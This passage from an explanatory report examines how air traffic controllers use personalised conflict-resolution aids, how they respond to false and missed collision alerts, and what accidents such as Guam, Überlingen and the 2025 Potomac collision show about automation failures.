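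Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual margin was to the one in the optimised advice. With the most detailed display, the closer half in Italy changed the planned separation for the 134-degree conflict by a median of 0 miles, and the other half changed it by 2.6 miles. In Sweden, the medians were 1.1 and 3.2 miles.

This may also explain why adding information did not raise acceptance overall. The text stated the aid's target separation, so controllers could more easily see whether they disagreed with it. As the display became more detailed, the closer half generally responded as well as before or better, while the other half tended to respond worse. Lower acceptance can be a sign that transparency is working if its purpose is to help controllers judge advice.

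The evidence for this pattern is suggestive. Seven measures, three displays and four cases allow 84 comparisons between the halves, of which about four would reach significance by chance. The paper reports 11 significant differences, ten of which favour the controllers with the closer margin. But the measures overlap, and each half had only seven or nine people.

### JARVIS and small samples

A newer European project, JARVIS, tested advice that reflects controllers' preferences as a group. The French aviation university ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space ran the trials in March 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that eight controllers took part, each with more than ten years' experience. According to ENAC (2025), they separated traffic under three conditions:

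- with an existing Airbus tool that detects conflicts and assesses alternative clearances
- with the same tool and a ranking of its proposals based on expert judgement
- with the same tool and a ranking learned from controllers' decisions.

Comparing the two rankings should show whether learning from controllers adds anything to asking experts what they prefer. The arrangement is also safer than letting a learned model invent clearances, because the model only ranks proposals that the tool has already found to be conflict-free. ENAC planned another session for May and promised results by the end of 2025. Its announcements give no outcome figures, though CORDIS lists a validation report for the assistant.

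A trial with eight controllers can show that advice appears too late or that a button is confusing. It can also detect a large difference between conditions, because each controller tries all of them, but it cannot detect smaller differences. Even if seven of the eight preferred the learned ranking to the expert one, the result would not be statistically significant (p = 0.07). Repeating the runs would give more precise estimates for those eight controllers, but not for controllers elsewhere.

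Rare problems are even harder to detect. If none of the eight controllers accepted a dangerous proposal, as many as 31% of all controllers might still do so, at the usual 95% confidence level. With the 32 controllers in the MAHALO analysis, that limit would be 9%. Both calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of controllers, which volunteers for automation research probably aren't.

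### The cost of copying

Advice is easiest to accept when it matches what the controller was about to do anyway, and that is also when it adds least. It may save some thinking and typing, but it will not improve traffic flow. A personal model can also learn bad habits. It would advise a controller who regularly leaves thin margins to turn A by 5 degrees, as usual, and the controller might take this advice as confirmation that 5.2 miles is enough.

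The survey describes how Guleria and colleagues tried to compromise. Their software generates several solutions between the controller's usual one and the quickest one, scores each for similarity and efficiency, and picks the one with the highest weighted total. The scores below are invented, and the weight is the share given to similarity.

| Solution | Similarity | Efficiency | Total at a weight of 0.5 | Total at a weight of 0.8 |
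|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's usual one | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| One in between | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The quickest | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

At 0.5 the software would propose the balanced solution, and at 0.8 the usual one. In tests, controllers liked the usual solution best, the balanced one almost as much, and the quickest one least. The small gap between the first two is encouraging, because it suggests that a solution can be more efficient without losing much acceptance.

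The right balance may depend on the controller's experience. Guleria's group compared two controllers. The more experienced one accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own, while the less experienced one sometimes adopted a colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Modelling the two controllers took more than 570 conflicts, and the models could predict only heading changes.

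The survey also suggests starting with highly personalised advice to win acceptance, then moving gradually towards more efficient solutions. This could help experienced controllers adapt, but they would have learned to trust the aid because its advice matched their own solutions, which is no evidence that its other advice is good. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform. Designers who take this approach should at least tell controllers when the balance changes between personalised and efficient advice.

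Timing involves a similar trade-off. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. That avoids wasted effort but leaves the controller with no solution of their own to compare with the aid's. The researchers also conclude that controllers don't need transparency as long as the system does the right thing. But a solution can match the controller's own and still be wrong, as when both overlook aircraft C. The Shannon controllers had been told that every advisory would solve the conflict, so that experiment measured their preferences and could not show whether they would catch a bad proposal.

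Personalisation is probably best used narrowly. Cocchioni and colleagues say that an aid should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where it can, and explain any departure from them. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers set their preferred separation. The system would then need one number from each controller instead of hundreds of solved conflicts, and it could enforce a safe minimum. This would remove a common reason for altering good advice, although it would not settle disagreements about which aircraft to move.

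### Trust and the job itself

Controllers decide how far to trust a tool over years of use, whereas experiments record whether they accept one proposal. For Project Bluebird, Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two British operations rooms and talked to 12 controllers and to instructors at a training college. The controllers had learned where each tool was reliable and where it needed watching, a pattern the researchers call "trust contours". One controller described a tool as "spot on" 90% of the time, but said of certain situations, "I've been caught out here before".

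Much of this knowledge comes from colleagues. British controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, and members pass on tips about the tools. A follow-up by Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, adds that controllers compare one tool with another when in doubt and are trained never to rely on tools alone. Controllers also use shortcuts and leave more unsaid with familiar colleagues, but work more formally and make their intentions explicit with newly qualified ones.

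These findings suggest a drawback of personalisation that the simulations could not reveal. If each controller's aid behaves differently, a colleague's warning about one aid's weak spots may not apply to another, and an aid that keeps learning may develop new weak spots. A shared aid with a few visible settings would better fit how controllers learn about their tools. The fieldwork describes how controllers judge reliability but does not measure how often they are right, so it cannot show that these informal methods would be enough for an aid that proposes clearances.

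Controllers may also accept every proposal and still dislike how automation has changed their job. The researcher Michèle Rieth studied the effects of automation through interviews, workshops and an online survey, and presented the findings in a EUROCONTROL webinar. According to Aviation Today, controllers need to feel competent, have control over decisions and feel connected to their colleagues. They said automation made the work safer and more efficient and reduced the effort of coordination. But they also said they were shifting from controlling traffic to monitoring a system, and losing meaningful parts of the work. They were still satisfied overall. Rieth expects controllers to be more likely to lose autonomy and competence when automation moves from providing information to making decisions.

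Matching a controller's style does not solve this problem and could make it worse, because the more closely an aid reproduces a controller's solutions, the less reason the controller has to work them out. Rieth recommends adaptable automation to protect controllers' skills and sense of autonomy. MAHALO offered more limited control by letting controllers change the advice, and Cocchioni and colleagues report that they generally appreciated this. The researchers think this freedom is worth a slight loss of efficiency when a controller makes an optimal solution worse.

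Controllers could also lose their skill at solving conflicts if an aid proposes a solution to every one. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified on a sector, but with such an aid they could meet that requirement while rarely solving a conflict themselves. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and keeping some hands-on work, which would mean regularly giving controllers traffic to handle without the aid's advice.

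## Alerts, false alarms and missed warnings

A controller who rejects an advisory usually has time to find another solution, but a short-term conflict alert gives at most two minutes' warning and no suggested solution. The controller therefore has only seconds to work out whether the danger is real, and false alarms are common.

### Setting the threshold

Each time the radar updates, the software extends both aircraft's tracks and checks whether they will come within a set distance and height of each other in a set time. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes the version used at Washington National Airport. That version runs separate checks for straight-line conflicts, manoeuvres and aircraft that are already close, and any of the three can set off the alert.

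Suppose one aircraft is cruising at flight level 360 and another is climbing towards its path at 2,000 feet a minute, cleared to stop at 350. The second is due to level off 40 seconds before the two come within 5 miles of each other. If the software looks 60 seconds ahead and has no data on the clearance, it will sound an alert 20 seconds before the climb ends. The alert will be needless if the crew level off as instructed. If the software looks only 30 seconds ahead, the climb will end 10 seconds before an alert is due, so none will sound. But if the crew misheard the level and keep climbing, the controller will get 30 seconds' warning of the loss of separation instead of 60.

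Better data, such as the level the crew have selected, could help the software tell these cases apart. Without better data, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

False alerts can outnumber true ones even when the software is quite accurate. Suppose it checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 5 are real conflicts. It catches 95% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 2% of the other 995 pairs. On average, it produces 4.75 true alerts and 19.9 false ones, so about 19% of alerts are real. Most are false because there are 199 times as many pairs without a conflict as with one. The table compares this example with two others, all invented.

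| Setting | Real conflicts caught | Other pairs flagged | Alerts per 1,000 pairs | Share of alerts that are real | Conflicts missed per 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 5% | 55 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 25 | 19% | 2.5 |
| Strict | 80% | 0.5% | 9 | 45% | 10 |

The share of alerts that are real also depends on how many conflicts controllers resolve before the software flags them. If they resolve four of the five conflicts first, fewer than 5% of the alerts at the middle setting will be real. A high share of false alarms can therefore be a sign that controllers are doing their job well.

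### Whether controllers stop listening

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in real traffic by analysing radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US en-route centres. For each alert, they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path and how quickly, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

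Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But centres with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only five centres. If each centre counts as one data point, only a correlation above 0.88 would be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The centres may also have differed in traffic or training. Radar tracks can't show why an aircraft turned, and a controller who turned one just after an alert may already have been planning to. The false-alarm rate of 47% is also well below the 81% in the worked example.

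Other estimates are higher, partly because researchers define a nuisance alert differently. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts from 5 en-route facilities and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. According to the NTSB's summary, controllers did not respond to 44% of the terminal alerts, and no operational errors followed. When controllers acted, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. The NTSB gives a nuisance rate of 81–87%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), by the same researchers, puts the rate at 62% en route and 44% in terminal areas.

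The two sets of figures are consistent if the lower set includes only alerts that needed no response and the higher set also includes alerts that came after the controller had acted. Adding 67% of the remaining terminal alerts to the 44% gives just over 81%, and the same calculation for en-route alerts gives just over 87%. If so, fewer than one in five alerts gave the controller useful new information.

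*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from an 11-month period in West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false. It warns that false alarms can lead controllers to ignore real ones (the cry-wolf effect), especially where several alarms share a sound. But the experts judged only two alerts true, which is far too few to show whether controllers had stopped responding.

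In the laboratory study *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task while a cockpit display warned them of traffic. As the display became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with its warnings less and did better at the tracking task.

Controllers may be less vulnerable because they watch the traffic themselves and can check an alert against what they already know. If so, they will become more vulnerable as aids take over more of the work. The Maastricht controller who overlooked a machine-handled flight in the "sea of blue aircraft" depended more on the conflict alert than a controller who had followed both flights would have.

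### Guam, 1997

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill while approaching Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. The radar system had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low, but it gave no alert for this flight.

The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) traces the problem to new software settings that staff prepared in March 1993 to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts. The settings, which took effect in February 1995, confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, excluding 96% of the area within 55 miles. Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre had reportedly agreed on this as a temporary measure, but nobody documented the agreement. An evaluation in July 1995 noted that the warning was inhibited, but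 the next version of the software, in 1996, kept the same settings.

The NTSB estimated that a working system would have warned the approach controller about 64 seconds before impact (findings reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). That would have been long enough for the controller to call the tower, the tower to call the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill. The approach controller, whose performance the investigators called substandard, had not monitored the flight after transferring it to the tower.

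Investigators attributed the accident mainly to the captain, who briefed and flew the approach poorly, and to the other crew members, who failed to monitor and challenge how he flew it. The FAA contributed by deliberately inhibiting the warning and managing the system poorly.

The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the accident, with settings adjusted to reduce needless alerts. It still produced about 18 a day, so the staff had been dealing with a real problem. But the quick repair suggests that they could have found a much better compromise during the two and a half years when the warning was off. The FAA also rechecked all 193 sites that had the warning and tested 23 of them with its own aircraft. One test flight, at Florence, South Carolina, revealed an inhibited area that nobody had known about.

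### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner about to land at Washington National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. The NTSB's final report describes the sequence of events.

| Time | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:46:02 | 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the airliner. They report it in sight and ask to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller approves. |
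| 20:47:33 | 26 | The conflict alert begins. |
| 20:47:39 | 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the airliner in sight. |
| 20:47:42 | 17 | The controller tells them to pass behind it, but one of the crew presses the transmit switch and blocks most of the message. |
| 20:47:44 | 15 | The crew again report an aircraft in sight and ask to keep clear by eye. The controller approves. |
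| 20:47:52 | 7 | The alert stops. |
| 20:47:59 | 0 | The alert restarts, and the aircraft collide. |

The controller took six seconds to respond because of an exchange with another helicopter, but the bigger problem was that the response gave neither crew a safety alert. FAA rules call for an alert that gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction such as "turn left immediately". The NTSB concluded that either crew could have acted in time if given such an alert. It suggests that the busy controller asked a question instead because that took less thought than working out a position, a distance and a manoeuvre.

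In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) told the NTSB's board that desensitisation to conflict alerts was a concern. Tower staff said the alerts were common and often concerned aircraft on diverging paths. In the 30 minutes before the collision, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, and radar recordings from the last 18 minutes show five separate activations.

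The controller responded within seconds, which doesn't fit a simple cry-wolf effect. The controller seems more likely to have underestimated the danger. The alert looks and sounds the same whichever of the three checks triggers it. The helicopter crew had said they could see the airliner, and close passes were routine. On two of the area's helicopter routes, the NTSB counted 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet between helicopters and aeroplanes from January 2018 to February 2025. Wickens and colleagues looked for changes in the aircraft's paths, so by their measure this case would probably count as no response.

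The NTSB mainly criticized a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and heavy reliance on pilots to avoid each other by eye. It also recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts reflect the severity of the conflict and train controllers to use the improved alerts.

### Warnings on the runway

Major US airports have a system called ASDE-X that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and warns the tower of likely collisions. In January 2023, an American Airlines 777 at New York's JFK airport crossed a runway without clearance while a Delta 737 was taking off on it. According to the NTSB, the controller cancelled the takeoff five seconds after the ASDE-X alarm sounded.

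In April 2024, a controller at the same airport cleared a Swiss A330 for takeoff while another controller had cleared four airliners to cross the runway. ASDE-X gave no alert because the A330 had not reached the speed and acceleration at which the software classifies an aircraft as departing (AVweb's *NTSB Releases Preliminary Reports On Two Airline Close Calls*). The crew saw the traffic and stopped. A lower threshold might have produced an alert, but it might also have produced false alerts for aircraft that were taxiing.

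The system failed for a different reason on 22 March 2026, when an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport. Both pilots died and 39 other people were injured. According to the investigators' preliminary findings, reported in AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, the controller cleared the truck and the vehicles with it to cross the runway when the jet was about a quarter of a mile away. The controller told the truck to stop eight seconds later and again eight seconds after that, but it kept accelerating.

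None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, and ASDE-X couldn't reliably distinguish them by radar. AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) reports that a replay showed two radar returns, neither of which crossed onto the runway. The software therefore had no track that conflicted with the jet's, and changing the alert threshold would not have fixed this. In May 2025, the FAA had urged airports with such systems to fit transponders to their vehicles.

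An alert might not have prevented the collision. The vehicles had been standing still before the clearance, so an alert could have come at most eight seconds before the controller's first call to stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one of the truck's two crew members did not realise the calls were for them until the controller said "Truck 1, stop, stop, stop", by which time the truck was on the runway.

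A second warning, red lights at the runway entrance, worked as designed. The lights go out two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing, presumably so that waiting traffic can go sooner. That is reasonable for a vehicle stopped at the line, but this truck was already moving, and the lights went out as it reached the runway's edge.

The FAA is extending surface surveillance to smaller airports. *FAA Deploys 100th Surface Surveillance System in ATC Modernization Push* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had installed 100 of 220 planned systems under its Surface Awareness Initiative. LaGuardia shows that vehicles, as well as the tower, may need new equipment.

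### Grading, timing and silencing alerts

Grading alerts would quickly show controllers which ones matter most. In the worked example, the software could issue a caution at the middle threshold and an urgent alert at the strict one. If every urgent case also meets the middle threshold, about 9 of the 25 alerts would be urgent, and 45% of those would be real. But only about 5% of the other 16 would be real, so controllers might learn to ignore cautions, including the few real ones.

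The grade should also reflect the danger. An FAA manager told the NTSB's hearing that the software could use different colours or sounds for the three checks. That would be an improvement, but it would be better to grade alerts by predicted distance and time remaining, because two aircraft that are already close may be moving apart, while two converging in a straight line may be 20 seconds from collision.

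An alert must leave enough time for everyone who has to act on it. At Washington, the controller had 20 seconds left after the initial delay. Chen and colleagues allowed nearly 18 seconds of radio time for a routine turn, and an exchange that long would have ended two seconds before the collision. An urgent call can be much shorter, so the NTSB's conclusion is plausible, but there was little time to spare. Predicting further ahead would give more time but also cause more false alerts.

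Warning pilots directly saves time without changing the threshold. Honeywell's SURF-A system alerts pilots when they are on course for a runway collision, and three Phoenix airports plan to test it with ground vehicles (Daleo (2026), in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*). In the air, the Washington airliner's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic. Traffic" but did not command a manoeuvre, because such systems suppress these commands at low altitude. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system with a lower altitude cut-off reduced collision risk by more than 90%. The NTSB wants the FAA to check that lowering the cut-off is safe before requiring it.

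Designers can also silence alerts in known false cases, provided they define those cases narrowly. For the climbing aircraft in the first example, the system could silence the alert if the crew had selected level 350, and restore it if they selected a higher level or climbed through 350. A broader rule can be dangerous even if it removes many nuisance alerts. At Washington, a rule that silenced alerts for helicopters whose crews had reported the other aircraft in sight would have silenced the alert on the night of the collision.

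The software should therefore record every alert it suppresses, along with the rule responsible, who approved that rule and when it expires. Staff could then check what happened to the aircraft afterwards. Even if none of 300 suppressed alerts were real, the true share of real alerts among those suppressed could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At Guam's rate of 18 nuisance alerts a day, collecting 300 would take about 17 days. The record would miss any alerts the software was unable to give, so technicians would also need test flights like the one at Florence to find those gaps.

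## Emergencies, wrong advice and loss of the aid

Controllers can't plan around a gap in their warnings that nobody knows about, but even a known weakness in an aid can leave them with very little time. An aid can work as designed in a situation its designers didn't plan for, such as a storm or an aircraft in distress. It can also give a wrong answer that looks just like its right ones, stop working, or lose its data.

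| | Situation outside the design | Wrong answer | Aid or data stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A storm lies across the proposed heading | The aid has no data on one aircraft and proposes a turn towards it | The planned paths disappear from the display |
| What the controller has to notice | That the aid's assumptions no longer hold | An error with no outward sign | The stop, which is obvious unless old data stay on the screen |
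| What the controller has to rebuild | Which routes and levels are still usable | The traffic around the error, then how far to trust the rest of the advice | Every flight the aid was handling, including its last clearance |
| What the controller has to do | Find a solution without the aid | Separate the aircraft and stop using the advice until someone finds the cause | Deal with the most urgent pairs, limit new traffic and switch to backups |

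### Time needed and time left

In the earlier worked example, A and B lose separation after about 263 seconds. If we ignore aircraft C, A can avoid this with a 10-degree right turn, provided it turns at least 111 seconds before separation would be lost. After that, it must turn through a larger angle. A 30-degree turn would work until 25 seconds before the loss of separation if the aircraft could turn instantly.

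The table below begins 120 seconds before the loss of separation, the most warning a short-term conflict alert gives. The 18 seconds for a radio exchange is close to the figure Chen and colleagues used. The other times are invented, and the last column allows three seconds to check each of 20 aircraft.

| Step, in seconds | Pilot refuses the proposed heading because of a storm | Aid missed the conflict, and the short-term alert sounds | Aid stops |
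|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Rebuild the picture | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| Decide | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Give the clearance by radio | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 48 | 93 |
| Time left before the loss of separation | 59 | 72 | 27 |

The 10-degree turn is too late in all three cases. The 30-degree turn works in the first two, but it leaves only two seconds to spare when the aid stops, and an airliner at this speed typically needs nearly half a minute to turn that far. The middle column is realistic, since the controllers in NASA's hidden-traffic experiment averaged 45 seconds to resolve a conflict that the software had flagged. The last column is somewhat pessimistic because a controller would check the closest aircraft first. But if the aid had several flights climbing or descending, the closest pair on the screen might not be the most urgent.

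### Situations outside the design

An aircraft that loses cabin pressure may have to descend at once, without waiting for a clearance. At 6,000 feet a minute, it loses vertical separation from a flight crossing 4,000 feet below after 30 seconds. A trajectory predictor that works from the flight plan will still show the aircraft cruising. The controller has to notice the descent, find the traffic underneath and move it, because the crew in trouble may be unable to follow instructions. An aid could help by listing every flight below the aircraft, but only if its designers had given it an emergency mode that ignores the flight plan.

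Closed airspace is easier for software to handle than storms. The route planner by Zou and colleagues already avoids closed airspace, provided someone enters the boundary. Storms are harder because they move and because two crews may disagree about whether the same gap is safe to fly through.

There is little evidence on AI aids built for emergencies. Torsi and colleagues argue that an AI partner would help controllers cope with unforeseen events, but their example of coping well is the airline crew who landed on the Hudson River in 2009 with no such partner. They also report that early CODA tests lowered controllers' perceived workload in dense traffic. The Madrid trial did not confirm this, and dense traffic is not an emergency. Leaving emergencies to the controller, as Veyrié and colleagues do, is sensible while the evidence is limited, but it means the controller loses help when the work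 is hardest.

Unusual situations also change how much work controllers have. *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control* (Edwards, Martin and colleagues, 2017) studied changes in traffic in the third of the NASA simulations mentioned earlier. Eight retired controllers managed arrivals to Phoenix and other traffic passing through the sector. In 90-minute runs, traffic went from high to low to high, or from low to high to low. The changes were gradual and expected, with ten minutes between one level and the next. In some runs the controllers did all the main tasks, while in others software found and resolved conflicts and the controllers only had to deliver arrivals on time. They rated their workload from 1 to 6.

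| Traffic and division of work | First period | Middle period | Last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-low-high, controller handles conflicts | 3.67 | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| High-low-high, software handles conflicts | 3.48 | 2.85 | 3.98 |
| Low-high-low, controller handles conflicts | 2.78 | 4.06 | 3.33 |
| Low-high-low, software handles conflicts | 2.59 | 3.60 | 3.01 |

The software seemed to reduce workload when traffic started low but not when it started high, though Edwards and colleagues did not test the difference between these averages. Arrivals were about equally punctual either way, with just over 90% crossing the last waypoint within 30 seconds of their scheduled time. Punctuality tended to slip around the times of the planned conflicts, even when the software was responsible for resolving them. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the controllers gave up some precision to make sure the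 conflicts didn't happen. If so, they were still doing part of the software's job, which would explain why it saved them so little effort.

Controllers found the last quiet period harder than the first, although the traffic was the same. The difference was significant when they handled the conflicts themselves, and nearly so when the software did (p = 0.061). A system that hands flights back as soon as traffic falls may therefore return them before the controller has recovered. The software never failed in these runs. Edwards and colleagues call for research on sudden, unexpected changes, which a storm or a broken aid would cause.

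### When a mostly reliable aid is wrong

Results from experiments on imperfect aids seem inconsistent. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts. The simulated traffic followed Free Flight, a concept in which pilots choose their own routes and have the main responsibility for staying apart. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with a reliable aid, but they detected one particular conflict better without the aid than with an imperfect one.

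In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), some aircraft flew freely and controllers still had to separate the rest. Controllers again detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid, and did significantly worse when the aid was imperfect. An aid that missed conflicts tended to do more harm than one that gave false alarms, though the difference was only marginal. This difference makes sense because a false alarm directs the controller to two aircraft that turn out to be safe, while a miss gives the controller no reason to look.

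Trapsilawati and colleagues, in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their 24 participants used an aid that also proposed solutions. Its bad advice solved the original conflict but caused another, either soon afterwards or later. Participants still performed better and had a lower workload with the aid than without it. After it gave bad advice, they trusted it less but relied on it just as much.

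Differences in the kind of error probably explain much of the disagreement. After a bad turn, the participants could still see the new conflict and correct it, but a conflict that the aid misses may stay unnoticed until it is too late. The experiments also measured different effects, and an aid can improve overall performance while making people worse at catching its mistakes.

Suppose a controller working alone detects 95% of conflicts. An aid detects 98%, and the controller, who now relies on it, catches only half of those it misses. (The numbers are invented, and assume that the controller acts on every conflict the aid detects.)

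| Out of 1,000 conflicts | Missed by the aid | Caught by the controller | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 950 | 50 |
| Aid that detects 98% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Aid that detects 90% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

With the better aid, total misses fall from 50 to 10, even though the controller catches only 50% of the conflicts the aid leaves and would have caught 95% alone. The weaker aid gives no benefit. The better aid would look excellent in an average over all conflicts but dangerous in a test of only the conflicts it misses. Both results would be correct, so a trial should report both.

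The controller's part of the work also varies from day to day. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that automation had missed for each one-point rise in workload above their own usual level. For each point of extra fatigue, they were 1.40 times less likely. If these figures are odds ratios, someone who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% when workload is one point higher and 57% when it is two points higher.

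More surprisingly, participants were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point by which their trust in the automation rose above its usual level. One would expect people who trust a machine more to rely on it too much and check it less. Participants may have trusted the automation more when they were coping well and had attention to spare, so the result is no reason to encourage trust. But it suggests that a low trust rating is not a reliable sign of careful checking. In the experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues, participants also lost trust in the aid without changing how much they relied on it.

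Researchers at ENAC have tested malfunctions in denser traffic, with more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at a time. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, controllers worked for eight minutes with high automation, eight with ordinary tools, and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. The malfunctions always came last, so their effects are hard to separate from those of tiredness. A better design would vary the order. It would also include long periods without malfunctions, because a controller who has seen the aid fail several times in eight minutes will watch it much more closely than one who has used it for a year without a problem.

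### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Swiss company skyguide was controlling both aircraft from Zurich. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

Technicians were working on the Zurich radar system that night, so it was running in a fallback mode. The separation minimum had gone up from 5 to 7 miles to allow for this, but the controller did not know that the visual short-term conflict alert was not working. A second controller had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, so the remaining controller was covering two positions and was busy at the other one with a late arrival for Friedrichshafen. The main telephone system was off and its backup had a fault, which added to that work because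 the controller could not reach the airport's tower.

About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe saw a conflict alert for the two aircraft and repeatedly phoned Zurich but could not get through.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | The onboard collision-avoidance systems warn both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
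| 36 | The onboard systems tell the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft |
| 0 | The aircraft, which have both been descending, collide |

The onboard systems had coordinated their commands, so the aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had obeyed. The Boeing crew did, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend. The controller could not see the onboard commands and believed this instruction had solved the problem.

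The BFU found that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew kept descending against their onboard system's command. It also blamed the staffing of the control centre and contradictory international rules about onboard systems. The international rules changed in 2003, and crews must now follow an onboard command even if it contradicts the controller. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew say the conflict is over.

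Giving the controller final authority would not have helped here, because the controller lacked the information needed to use it well. Authority has to go to whichever person or system has the best data in the time available, and everyone involved has to know in advance which one that is. The same applies to an aid that sends clearances itself. If an onboard system orders an aircraft to climb, the aid has to immediately stop sending that aircraft instructions, without waiting for the controller, so it needs to receive the onboard command automatically. The BFU recommended developing a way to send these commands to the ground.

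Überlingen also shows that several smaller losses can together make a fallback fail. The larger separation minimum was a reasonable precaution for a degraded radar system, but it only helped a controller who was watching the right screen. The visual alert, the second controller and the telephone were all missing, and any one of them might have made up for the loss of the others. Managers therefore have to consider the combined effect of such losses before they approve maintenance, and tell controllers exactly which functions they will lose.

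### The US ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radio and radar data became unreliable at 17 of the 22 US en-route centres (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The FAA stopped nearly all departures nationwide at around 3:54 p.m. and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

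The trouble came from the communications network. More than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded it until L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked traffic from two sites. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician was trying to install a router on a faulty fibre line in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bedford said the technician forced the change through, which set off a cascade on the backup copper line. L3Harris (2026) instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. The router's maker says its device worked as the installer had configured it.

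Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ruled out the SMART routing tool as the cause that same evening, because it has no connection to the systems that run controllers' radar displays. Investigators had not yet found the cause, but their findings since then support him. A tactical aid could not be kept separate like this, because it needs the radar and flight data that became unreliable.

The data failed intermittently, which is harder for a tactical aid to handle than a complete loss. If a radar feed freezes for 30 seconds, an aircraft flying at 480 knots will be 4 nautical miles from where the display shows it. Two aircraft flying towards each other at that speed will be 8 nautical miles closer together than they appear. An aid that kept using the old positions could report them as safely apart when they were about to lose separation. The aid should therefore show the age of its data and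 withdraw its advice once the data are too old.

The aircraft already in the air landed safely using what Duffy called "well-known procedures", according to Bohrer and D'Innocenzio in *INSIDE THE FAA'S COMMUNICATION BREAKDOWN*. That is good evidence that US controllers can manage a serious but partial loss of data when no new flights are taking off. But the FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations, not all of them caused directly by the stop, and The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) puts the number of passengers affected over three days at 1.5 million.

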